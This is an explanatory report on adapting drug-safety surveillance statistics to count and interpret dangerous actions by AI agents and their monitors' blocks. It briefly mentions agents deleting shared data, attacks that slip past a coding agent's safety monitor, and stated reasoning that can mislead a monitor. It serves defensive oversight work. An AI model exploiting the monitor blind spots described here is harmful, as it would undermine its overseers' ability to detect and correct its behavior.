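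A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, discards uneventful periods. Each day the developer adds the new count to a running sum and subtracts an allowance k. If the result is negative, the sum restarts at zero:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + today's count − k)

The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. To detect an r-fold increase over an expected daily count μ, the usual allowance is k = μ(r − 1)/ln r. For a doubling from 5 a day to 10, k is about 7.2. Because k is above the normal rate, S keeps falling back to zero on normal days. If the counts after the change are 9, 11, 8, 12 and 10, S rises from zero to 1.8, 5.6, 6.4, 11.2 and 14.0. With h = 12, the alarm comes on the fifth day.

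If the daily counts are independent and Poisson with mean μ, the chance of a false alarm within n days is at most n/rʰ. Here that bound is 200/2¹², or 4.9%, so the chart is about nine days faster than MaxSPRT at a similar risk of false alarms.

The chart also detects gradual drift if the expected count stays fixed. If the developer recalculates the expected count every week from the previous two weeks, it rises along with a slow increase, which may never raise an alarm.

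*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied related methods to public reports of AI incidents. It covered 75 incidents with self-driving cars over 128 months, with an average reporting delay of 170 days, and found the statistical models inadequate without expert judgment. Telemetry arrives much sooner and in far larger amounts, so these methods may work better on it.

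### When the right category is unknown

An increase can go unnoticed if the category is too broad or too narrow, and the developer may not know in advance which level is right. The tree-based scan statistic tests every level of a hierarchical list, such as MedDRA, at once. According to *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, Kulldorff proposed the statistic in 2003 for disease surveillance, and drug-safety researchers first used it in 2013.

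One version uses the same formula as MaxSPRT for each branch of the tree. The table applies it to a new agent version.

| Category | Expected | Observed | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys data | 400 | 415 | 0.3 |
| Deletes shared data | 12 | 25 | 5.3 |
| Deletes branches on a shared server | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Deletes shared files | 5 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Deletes rows from a shared database | 3 | 7 | 1.9 |

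The increase is clear at the middle level. None of the three narrow categories would raise much concern alone, and the increase can't be seen at all in the broadest one.

The highest value on a tree is high partly because the scan picks it from many, so the test compares it with the highest value from each of thousands of simulated trees with no real increase. For one category chosen in advance, 25 or more events when 12 were expected would happen by chance about once in 1,500 times. That would still be notable on a tree of 50 categories, but on a tree of several thousand, chance would often produce a similar result. Rerunning the scan every day requires a further correction.

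*Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* gives another version, which compares each branch with the rest of the tree. Like the PRR, that version misses an increase proportional across all behaviors.

### What is different for agents

An agent version may be replaced before a test finishes. In Kulldorff and Silva's calculations, with a minimum of three events, monitoring that ends after 5 expected events detects a doubling of the event rate 51% of the time, compared with 94% after 20. A developer that restarts its counts with every release could retire several versions in a row, each twice as dangerous as the original, without an alarm. It would help to run a second test that carries the count across related versions and keeps the original version's rate as its baseline.

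The expected counts are also uncertain. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that this form of MaxSPRT treats the reference rate as known without error. Suppose the 3 expected events in the earlier example came from 12 events in older versions with four times as much use. With so few events, the true expected count could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5.2, which would put the statistic for 8 observed events anywhere from 6.5 down to 0.6. The binomial form of MaxSPRT avoids this problem by comparing the new version directly with the older ones. The new version has a fifth of the combined use but 8 of the 20 events. In a single test, the p-value for this is 3.2%, compared with 1.2% when the developer treats the expected count of 3 as exact.

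Comparisons with older data can also mislead when data collection changes. Davis describes an early trial run in which an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, contrary to earlier studies. The health plans had probably become better at collecting data, so they recorded more seizures in later years. Once the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine appeared safer. A developer that improves its logging between two releases could wrongly conclude that the newer one is more dangerous. Running both releases during the same weeks avoids this problem, although the people who choose each one may still differ.

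Agent use also follows daily and weekly cycles. If unattended jobs make up more of the traffic at weekends and cause more blocks per session, a single average rate would produce alarms every Saturday. The expected count should therefore be a sum over hours and types of use, each with its own rate. A CUSUM can follow the cycle too, because the allowance for detecting a doubled rate is 1.44 times each day's expected count.

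If a developer releases a new model, a stricter monitor and a new tool on the same day, it can't use any of these tests to determine which one caused a jump. It could instead introduce them a week or two apart, or give different combinations to randomly chosen groups of users.

Counts can also shrink when reviewers decide that some blocks were false alarms. If they remove 3 of the 8 events, the statistic falls from 2.85 to about 0.55. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* describes how to correct the threshold for events that are later removed. The expected count has to go through the same review, or the comparison is unfair.

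### How long detection takes

Silva and Kulldorff, in *Continuous versus group sequential analysis*, advise collecting data as often as possible and testing whenever new data arrive. Vaccine researchers usually have to wait for new data. The Vaccine Safety Datalink tests weekly, and *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly tests. A developer could test every hour, so the time it takes to detect an increase in a behavior would depend mostly on how common the behavior normally is and how large the increase is.

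Kulldorff and Silva report the average time to an alarm in expected events. The table converts their figures for monitoring up to 100 expected events, with a minimum of three events, into days at three invented base rates. These times apply when the increase is present from the start.

| True increase | Expected events before an alarm | Days at 10 expected a day | Days at 1 a day | Days at 1 every ten days |
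|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 28.5 | 2.9 | 29 | 285 |
| 2 times | 8.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 89 |
| 3 times | 2.8 | 0.3 | 3 | 28 |
| 10 times | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3 |

The detection delay is inversely proportional to the base rate. If a developer reviews only 10% of its traffic, it observes a tenth of the events and waits ten times as long. The delay depends even more on the size of the increase. For an r-fold increase, the delay, measured in the number of events expected at the base rate, is roughly the alarm threshold divided by (r × ln r − r + 1). For small increases, halving the excess over the base rate makes the delay about four times as long.

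By the time the alarm goes off, about 18 events have occurred if the rate has doubled, and about 43 if it has risen by half. The delay does little harm if the monitor blocked every event, but 43 is a lot if the events are deletions that went through.

Testing many pairs adds to the delay. If a developer ran this test on all 5,000 pairs with a Bonferroni correction, the threshold would rise from 3.7 to roughly 13. A doubling would then take about 34 expected events to detect instead of 9. The Vaccine Safety Datalink kept its thresholds low by choosing five to seven outcomes for each vaccine in advance. A developer could likewise choose a few severe behaviors in advance to test continuously, and check the remaining pairs once a week with the false discovery rate procedure.

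## How monitors and people distort the record

A statistical test can rule out chance as the cause of a rise in blocks, but the agent's behavior may still be the same as before. A log contains only the events that a monitor or a person noticed, so

recorded events = true events × chance of recording each one

and false alarms come on top. When a developer compares two weeks or two model versions, any difference in the recording chance multiplies the result:

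ratio of recorded counts = ratio of true counts × ratio of recording chances

Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous deletions a week (an invented number) and the monitor catches 60. If an update lets it catch 90 of every 100, the recorded count rises by half even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed. If attempts also fall to 67, the count stays at about 60 and doesn't show the improvement.

The chance of recording an incident varies between products, behaviors and months, which distorts comparisons. A low chance would do little harm if it were constant, since a monitor that always catches 60% of incidents still gives the right ratio between two weeks. Drug-safety specialists have the same problem, and Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, insist on separate terms for what people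 report and what happens to patients. They call an unusually high share of reports a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and use "risk" to mean the probability and severity of the harm itself.

### Three biases in drug reports

Most drug side effects are never reported to regulators. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarizes a review by Hazell and Shakir, who collected 43 estimates from 37 studies in 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. At those two limits, doctors would report 18% or 2% of cases, so one side effect could have nine times as many reports in the database as another that is equally common.

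Serious drug reactions are not reliably reported more often than other reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 cases reached the national reporting program. At one Australian center, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. These estimates depend on how the researchers found the unreported cases, and some of those cases may not have been caused by the drug, but these problems can't explain such a large gap.

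Dangerous actions can be missing from agent logs because the monitor misjudged a command, an allow rule let it through unchecked, or the user had switched off permission checks. Some behaviors are also easier to notice than others. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* suggests that people report striking events, such as suicidal behavior, more readily than inconspicuous ones. Users will probably complain more often about a deleted database than about an agent that quietly read a file of passwords, even if the password reads are more common.

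Publicity has the opposite effect, because it prompts reports that people would not otherwise have sent. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found an extreme example in 20.7 million US reports. The HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil had a reporting odds ratio of 157.9 for osteonecrosis (the death of bone that has lost its blood supply) outside the jaw. Many patients were suing over the drug, and lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the cases. When Qi and colleagues used only reports from health professionals, the ratio fell to 6.33. In databases from Canada and Japan, which contain fewer solicited reports, the ratios were 6.24 and 10.5.

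The lawsuits therefore seem to have inflated the US figure about 25-fold, though some association remained. The filter is imperfect because doctors also hear about lawsuits. Other evidence for this bias is weaker. *Characteristics of Adverse Events Following Immunization Reporting in Children* describes a 2011 rise in Japanese reports about a human papillomavirus vaccine, after a public campaign promoted it. The campaign's guideline warned that children might faint, which may have prompted more reports of fainting. But the vaccine was also new, and the argument rests mostly on timing.

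After a widely reported incident with an AI agent, users might reject more commands of the same kind and send more complaints, and the developer might add a rule to the monitor. Each of these would raise the count. Splitting the records by source, as Qi and colleagues did, would help explain the rise. If complaints about deletions triple while an unchanged monitor blocks as many deletions as before, publicity is a more likely cause than a change in the agent's behavior.

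New drugs can also attract extra reports. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* describes the Weber effect, in which the number of reports peaks one to two years after a drug goes on sale. The evidence for this effect is mixed. *Diverging Safety Signals* examined three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and found the effect for only one of them. *Comparison of Hemorrhagic Risk between Prasugrel and Clopidogrel* found no sign of it for prasugrel, which prevents blood clots. US reports of bleeding with the drug rose from 227 in the first two years to 305 in the next two.

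An early peak can also be real. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* used data from a program meant to follow every patient who took iguratimod, an arthritis drug, so the results depended less on doctors' willingness to send in reports. Side effects were most frequent just after launch and fell significantly after the manufacturer introduced safety measures. A developer should not dismiss a high count in a new model's first weeks as a launch effect. With agents, however, an early peak can also occur because developers sometimes release a model with especially cautious safeguards and relax them later.

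### When the monitor changes

Anthropic's June announcement of Claude Fable 5, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The safeguards sent nearly all biology questions to a less capable model. Many of these questions were almost certainly harmless, but Anthropic wanted a safety margin while it refined the classifier, the small AI system that decides which requests to reroute.

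Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to include detailed exceptions for harmless uses, then retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 can now answer many more questions about lab results or symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model.

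Biology fallbacks would fall steeply in August even if users asked the same questions as in July, so the drop is not evidence that users lost interest in dangerous biology or that Fable 5 became safer.

The effect on total fallbacks depends on the share that concerned biology. Suppose biology accounts for 80% of fallbacks in a chat app and 10% in a coding tool. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks would then reduce the chat app's total by 68% and the coding tool's by only 8.5%. An analyst who saw only the totals might look for something unusual about the chat users.

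Other changes to Anthropic's safeguards in 2026 would also have affected the counts:

- In June, Fable 5 had a safeguard for requests about building advanced language models that limited the model's help without telling the user. After an outcry, according to the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic began sending these requests visibly to Claude Opus 4.8. That would add fallbacks to the record without any change in what people asked.
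- By August, the substitute for flagged biology requests was Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A count of fallbacks to Opus 4.8 would have dropped for this reason alone.
- In September, Anthropic released new models and changed its safeguards in the same update. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

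Models available at the same time can have different thresholds too. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

The same decision by a safeguard can leave different records. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the classifier flagged a prompt in Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event. Through the interface for other companies' software, the same flag produced a refusal unless the customer had enabled a fallback. A search for refusals would find these but could miss the flagged prompts in Claude Code.

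Updating a monitor can raise some counts and lower others. After Apollo Research's attacks on the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic gave the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the updated monitor caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Some categories of block could therefore become rarer after an improvement.

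Drug databases have similar breaks. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes a rise in German reports about ADHD drugs between 2017 and 2018 to a new requirement for companies to forward reports of non-serious reactions. Most of the increase came from non-serious reports and from consumers, which fits that explanation. A developer can make a similar check if each record includes the versions of the monitor and its rules. If a jump begins in the same hour as a monitor update and affects only the rule that changed, the update is the most likely cause.

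### Tired reviewers

When users approve commands themselves, the chance of recording a dangerous one depends on their attention. In Anthropic's study, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while its monitor blocked 89%. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

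Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The monitor's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic makes the product and published the study in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop from 17% to 5%, because the people who reach 50 prompts could be the ones who approve everything quickly. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to ordinary users, but the important finding for telemetry is that the chance of a rejection changes with session length.

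Suppose 1,000 dangerous commands reach users as prompts, and 20% of them come after the 50th prompt. At the study's rates, users would reject about 146. If a new model encourages longer sessions and the share rises to 60%, they would reject only 98. Rejections would fall by a third, and the new model would appear safer even though it proposed just as many dangerous commands.

Switching from manual approval to auto mode has a larger effect in the other direction. The monitor stopped 937 of the planted commands and the testers stopped 143, so the same dangerous commands would produce about 6.5 times as many recorded stops after the switch. The developer should therefore count the two modes separately.

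### What monitors miss

People also find problems that no monitor reports. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automated monitors detected the rest.

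Chen and colleagues give several reasons for the difference. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The AI services' monitoring was also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 for other services. Their false alarm rate was higher, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

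Most of these incidents were not dangerous behavior by a model. Of the serious cases that Chen and colleagues examined closely, about half involved poor performance, such as slow responses, and more than a third were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output or faulty content filters, but users often had to report bad output. We also can't use the 38.3% figure to work out what share of all incidents the monitors missed, because the data leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

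Developers need user complaints as well as automated records. In early 2026, users reported that Claude Code's work had become worse. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problem. It eventually traced the decline to several changes that affected different parts of the traffic at different times. One was an instruction to be less wordy, which lowered code quality when combined with other changes.

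A model's stated reasoning can mislead a monitor that relies on it, so the dangerous events missing from the record may not be a random sample of all dangerous events.

### Public incident databases

The chance that an incident is recorded is even less certain in public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on news reports and volunteers. Abraham and colleagues checked one of them, the AI Incident Database, against a better record from California, which requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and to report each year how far the cars drove.

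From January 2019 to February 2025, the public database had at most 4 self-driving incidents in any month, while the state's records had up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

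Abraham and colleagues also used each source separately to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.062, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some mismatch is expected because the state's records include minor collisions that no journalist would write about. Even so, the public counts were a poor guide to how the number of collisions changed.

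Public databases also lack exposure data, which would show how much each system is used. For self-driving cars, California's mileage records supply a denominator for part of the period. The number of incidents was flat while the number per million miles fell, but the fall was not statistically significant. Nobody counts the use of deepfake software, so Abraham and colleagues estimated it from the number of users who had bookmarked eight such programs on GitHub. Bookmarks measure interest, which may be very different from use.

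Sidhu and colleagues describe two more reasons the databases are hard to compare. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the EU's legal definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. The AI database also has a leaderboard of people who submit reports, to encourage more submissions. That should improve coverage, but the count may also grow because volunteers are submitting more reports, even if incidents aren't becoming more common.

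### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often its monitor is wrong, it can in principle calculate the true rate from the number of blocks. Let b be the share of calls the monitor blocks, f its false positive rate, s the share of dangerous calls it catches and p the true share of dangerous calls. Then

b = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and therefore

p = (b − f)/(s − f)

Subtracting the false positive rate from the share of calls blocked works well for common events but fails for rare ones, because the two numbers are nearly equal. If one call in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitor catches 83% of dangerous calls, they add 0.00083 percentage points to the share blocked. If the false positive rate is 0.4% and the developer's estimate of it is off by 0.01 percentage points, the error is about twelve times that contribution.

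| False positive rate the developer assumes | Calculated dangerous calls per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.39% | 13 |
| 0.40% (correct) | 1 |
| 0.41% | −11 |

Anthropic's published rate comes from 10,000 calls and is uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points, ten times the error in this table. The developer would need about 1.5 million calls already known to be harmless to reduce the uncertainty to 0.01 points, and more than 200 million to reduce it to the size of the true contribution.

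If investigators remove false alarms by hand, there is no need to subtract an estimate of them. Suppose they confirm 83 dangerous calls among the blocks and the monitor catches 83% of such calls. The true number is then about 100. If the catch rate could be anywhere from 70% to 91%, the estimate ranges from 91 to 119, which is precise enough for most purposes. Investigators can't read 40,000 blocks a day, but they could read every block triggered by a single rule for severe behavior.

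### Random audits and planted cases

To learn what the monitor misses, a developer can randomly sample the actions it allowed and have people or a more thorough model examine them. The sample has to be random because any other choice, such as following up complaints, would again favor events that somebody noticed. It should also include actions from sessions that ran without a monitor.

Drug researchers similarly estimate under-reporting by comparing voluntary reports with a study that actively looks for side effects. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) did this for two kinds of eye drops in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. They calculated the number of side effects per 10,000 daily doses in each source and based their estimate on the ratio.

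For very rare behaviors, a simple random audit has to be very large. If the monitor lets through 17 dangerous calls among about 10 million allowed ones, auditors would have to examine nearly 600,000 calls to find one on average. They can do better by sampling risky kinds of action more heavily. Suppose 50,000 of the allowed calls delete something on a shared system, and 10 of the 17 misses are among them (the 50,000 and the 10 are invented figures). A random audit of 10,000 of these calls would find two misses on average, and each would represent five among the 50,000. Auditors would need a separate sample of the remaining calls, drawn at a lower rate, to look for the other seven misses.

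Auditors get tired too, and a person who rejects 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts would make a poor reference standard. Auditors should probably work in short sessions, with some known dangerous cases mixed in so that the developer can measure how many they catch.

The same method can test the monitor. Every week, a developer can add a fixed set of harmful-looking actions to the monitor's input, without running any of them, and record the share it blocks. With 1,000 actions and a true block rate of 83%, the measured share would usually be within about 2 percentage points of the true rate. If the share rises from 83% to 92% on the day of an update, the developer should expect the monitor to block about 11% more real harmful actions, even if the agents behave as before.

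Planted cases can only cover dangers somebody has thought of. They may be easier to recognize than real cases, but they can also be harder. Anthropic describes Apollo Research's attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The share of planted cases the monitor catches is therefore more useful for detecting changes in the monitor than for estimating how many real events it misses.

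### Re-running a fixed monitor

When a monitor has changed, a developer can run one fixed version of it over the logs from before and after the change. Any remaining difference comes from something else, such as the agents, the users or their tasks. With Fable 5, for example, Anthropic could run the June classifier on September's biology requests. If it flagged as many per million as in June, the drop in fallbacks would be due to the new classifier.

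Rerunning a fixed monitor on old sessions requires logs of everything the original monitor received, so short retention periods limit how far back it can go. The original monitor also affected what happened in those sessions. After a block, the agent may have tried something safer, and the log can't show what it would have done if the command had gone through. A fixed monitor becomes less suitable as agents gain new tools that its rules don't mention.

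The developer can use fewer resources by running the old and new monitors side by side for a week or two, with only one able to block actions. If the old monitor flags 200 deletions and the new one flags 300, the developer can divide the new monitor's later deletion counts by 1.5 to compare them with earlier counts. But this factor holds only while the mix of actions stays similar, and each category should have its own factor.

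Records that do not depend on a monitor's judgment provide another check. When Anthropic used a model to classify Claude Code sessions, it compared the labels with automatic records of whether lines of code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions that the model had labeled as creating or modifying code did contain such changes. For branch deletions, the shared server's log would list every deletion that went through, including those the monitor allowed, but not the attempts that the monitor stopped.

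### Estimating missed events from two monitors

Comparing what two monitors flag in the same traffic can give a rough estimate of how many events both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose one monitor finds 40 dangerous events, another finds 30, and 20 events are on both lists. The first monitor found 20 of the second one's 30 events, or two-thirds. If the monitors work independently, the first should also have found about two-thirds of all events, which puts the total at 60:

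estimated total = 40 × 30/20 = 60

Together the monitors found 50 different events, so about 10 more are missing from both lists. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be from just over 50 to about 70. Investigators should remove false alarms before estimating the total. Two monitors will often raise different false alarms, which lengthen both lists without adding to the overlap and so inflate the estimate.

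Independence is the weak point. Anthropic's study of testers allows a check, because the true number of dangerous commands was 1,053. Its published totals imply the following counts:

| | Monitor blocked the command | Monitor allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The formula gives 937 × 143/137, or about 978 commands. That total is only 7% too low, but the estimate of how many commands both the testers and the monitor missed is much worse. Together they stopped 943, so the formula implies that they missed 35, when they actually missed 110. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked and only 5% of those it allowed, so some commands were evidently harder for both to recognize.

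Two monitors built on the same model would probably share even more blind spots. Monitors that use different evidence would make a better pair, such as one that reads commands and one that examines network connections. But if each specializes in events that the other can't detect, they will catch few of the same events and the estimate will be too high.

### How large would the error have to be?

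When no correction is reliable, a developer can calculate how large a recording error would have to be to explain the result. Qi and colleagues did this for drugs that seemed to be associated with osteonecrosis in patients with no recorded use of steroids, which are a well-known cause of the condition. Some of these patients may have taken steroids anyway. About five unrecorded steroid users among the 43 mycophenolate cases would have been enough to remove that drug's signal, compared with about 110 among the 117 imiglucerase cases. Missing steroid records could therefore plausibly explain the mycophenolate signal but are very unlikely to explain the imiglucerase signal, which could still have other causes.

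An agent's monitor can't catch more than 100% of events, which limits how much better detection can increase confirmed catches. If the monitor already catches 83% of dangerous deletions, a perfect replacement would increase confirmed catches by only a fifth. If it catches 70%, a perfect replacement would increase them by 43%. So if confirmed catches double from either of these rates while the share of traffic under review stays the same, better detection can't be the whole explanation. The limit doesn't apply to unconfirmed blocks, since a stricter monitor can produce many times as many false alarms.

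## Separating the agent's behavior from who uses it and for what

Two versions of an agent can have different rates of dangerous actions just because different people use them for different work, even if the monitor is perfect. Epidemiologists call this confounding. A confounder affects both which version people use and their risk of harm, so a version can appear to cause harm that would have happened anyway.

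### Riskier patients and newer drugs

In the late 1990s drug companies introduced COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs such as ibuprofen. Trials confirmed the advantage, but people still reported many side effects from the new drugs. In *Prescription channeling of COX-2 inhibitors and traditional nonselective nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, Moride, Ducruet and colleagues (2005) compared about 68,000 patients in Quebec who received a COX-2 inhibitor in 2000 with 12,418 who received an older painkiller. The odds of receiving the new drug instead of an old one were 4.2 times as high for patients aged 75 or over as for those under 55, and 1.6 times as high for patients who had already taken medicine to protect their stomachs as for those who had not. Age and earlier stomach trouble both raise the risk of bleeding, whichever painkiller a patient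 takes.

Drug-safety specialists call this channeling, because doctors steer certain patients toward certain drugs. One author worked for Pharmacia, which sold a COX-2 inhibitor and would have welcomed an explanation that cleared the drug. But the trials support the same conclusion. *Nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), cyxlooxygenase-2 selective inhibitors (coxibs) and gastrointestinal harm* (Moore, Derry and colleagues, 2006) reports that three large randomized trials with 34,460 patients found about half as much serious stomach trouble with the new drugs. Three studies of ordinary practice also found about half the risk, after adjusting for differences between patients. If a drug halves the risk of bleeding and doctors give it to patients with twice the usual risk, an unadjusted comparison will show no benefit.

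*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives other examples. Antidepressants can seem to cause suicidal thoughts because doctors prescribe them to people with severe depression, and insulin can seem to cause heart attacks because many patients start it when their diabetes is advanced.

The people who use a product also change after its launch. *Accounting for the increase in NSAID expenditure* cites a finding that the share of lowest-risk patients receiving a COX-2 inhibitor rose from 12% in 1999 to 35% in 2002. It also cites a study of rheumatology patients in which the choice of drug had little to do with their risk, so channeling, the tendency to prescribe a drug to patients with a particular level of risk, has to be measured rather than assumed.

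### How much agent users differ

For agents, the worry is that demanding users adopt the newest model first and give it their riskiest work. There is some evidence that people choose models this way. Anthropic (2026) looked at a week of use in February for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. On its chat service, 34% of tasks typical of software developers went to Opus, then its strongest class of model, compared with 12% of tasks typical of tutors. Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that a task would earn in the US labor market, and by 2.8 points among customers who build Claude into their own software. Well-paid work isn't necessarily dangerous, but a mistake on a company's live database probably does more harm than one in a homework exercise.

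Users also differ in how they supervise agents. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without any approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with 20% for newcomers. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5%. Experienced users seem to have replaced approving each step with watching and stepping in. A version popular with them would therefore produce fewer rejected prompts and more interruptions, even if the agent behaved the same as in other versions.

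Supervision also varies with the task. In software that other companies build on Claude, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users, though Anthropic can't measure experience in that data.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, measured users' expertise in the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a novice. In a typical novice session, the agent took about 5 actions per prompt, compared with 12 in an expert session. If every action carried the same small risk, an expert's prompt would be about 2.4 times as likely to lead to an accident.

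Much of that gap seems to come from differences in the work. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale added only 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions (1.09⁴).

The mix of work changes as well. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying it or running it on servers, rose from 14% to 21%. If a dangerous behavior occurred only when agents operated software, its rate per session would have risen by half even if the agent had not changed. A rush of new users can have a similar effect. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic suspects this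 is one reason the longest stretches of uninterrupted work became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

### Two identical versions

In an invented example, two versions of an agent each have a million sessions. Experts account for 20% of the sessions with version A and 80% of those with version B. With either version, experts have 10 dangerous events per 100,000 sessions and novices have 2.

| | Version A: sessions | Version A: events | Version B: sessions | Version B: events |
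|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 200,000 | 20 | 800,000 | 80 |
| Novices | 800,000 | 16 | 200,000 | 4 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 36 | 1,000,000 | 84 |

The crude rates, which don't account for differences between users, are 3.6 per 100,000 for A and 8.4 for B. B looks 2.3 times as dangerous as A, although the two versions are identical. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 1.6 to 3.4, so a statistical test would find the difference statistically significant.

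Splitting the users into groups, or strata, removes the difference. Among experts the rate is 10 for both versions, and among novices it is 2 for both. To get a single figure for each version, the developer can calculate what its rate would be if both had the same mix of users:

standardized rate = (share of experts × rate among experts) + (share of novices × rate among novices)

Experts account for half of all sessions in the example, so the standardized rate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 for each version, and the ratio is 1.0.

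Confounding can also hide a real problem. Suppose B doubles everyone's risk, to 20 for experts and 4 for novices, but this time novices account for 80% of B's use and experts account for 80% of A's. B's crude rate is then 7.2 and A's is 8.4, so B looks safer even though it is more dangerous.

A single confounder can explain only a limited difference in rates. If experts have five times the risk of novices, the mix of users can't make B's rate more than five times A's, even if every B user is an expert and every A user is a novice. If B's rate were eight times A's, the developer would have to look for another cause.

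### Comparing like with like

Stratification is easy to explain and check, but the number of groups grows quickly. The study of 400,000 sessions sorted work into nine kinds and expertise into five levels, which makes 45 groups. Adding five bands of task value and seven months would make 1,575. With the 120 events in the example, most of these groups would have no events. Some methods combine many small groups into one ratio, but a group helps only if it has sessions from both versions.

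The labels must also be present and accurate. Anthropic could infer the user's occupation in only about 70% of the sessions. Cutroneo and colleagues advise checking drug reports for missing and duplicate information before analyzing them, especially when splitting patients into groups.

Adding controls can shrink or widen a measured difference. In its Economic Index, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Comparing users within the same narrow task reduced the gap to about 3 points, and adding controls for model, type of use and country raised it to 4.

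When there are too many characteristics for separate strata, the developer can combine them into a propensity score, the estimated chance that a session would use version B given what was known before it began, such as the age of the account, the size of the company and the user's first request. The developer then pairs each B session with an A session that has the same score. In the example, user type is the only characteristic, so expert sessions score 80% and novice sessions 20%. The developer can form 200,000 pairs of expert sessions and 200,000 pairs of novice sessions, with 24 events among the A sessions and 24 among the B sessions.

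Matching gives the right answer here but discards 72 of the 120 events, a substantial loss when events are rare. Weighting keeps all the events. It counts each session as one divided by the probability that a user of that type would be on that version, so an expert session on B counts 1.25 times and a novice session on B counts five times. Both versions then have a weighted rate of 6. But B's four novice events now count as 20, so one more or less by chance would noticeably change B's rate.

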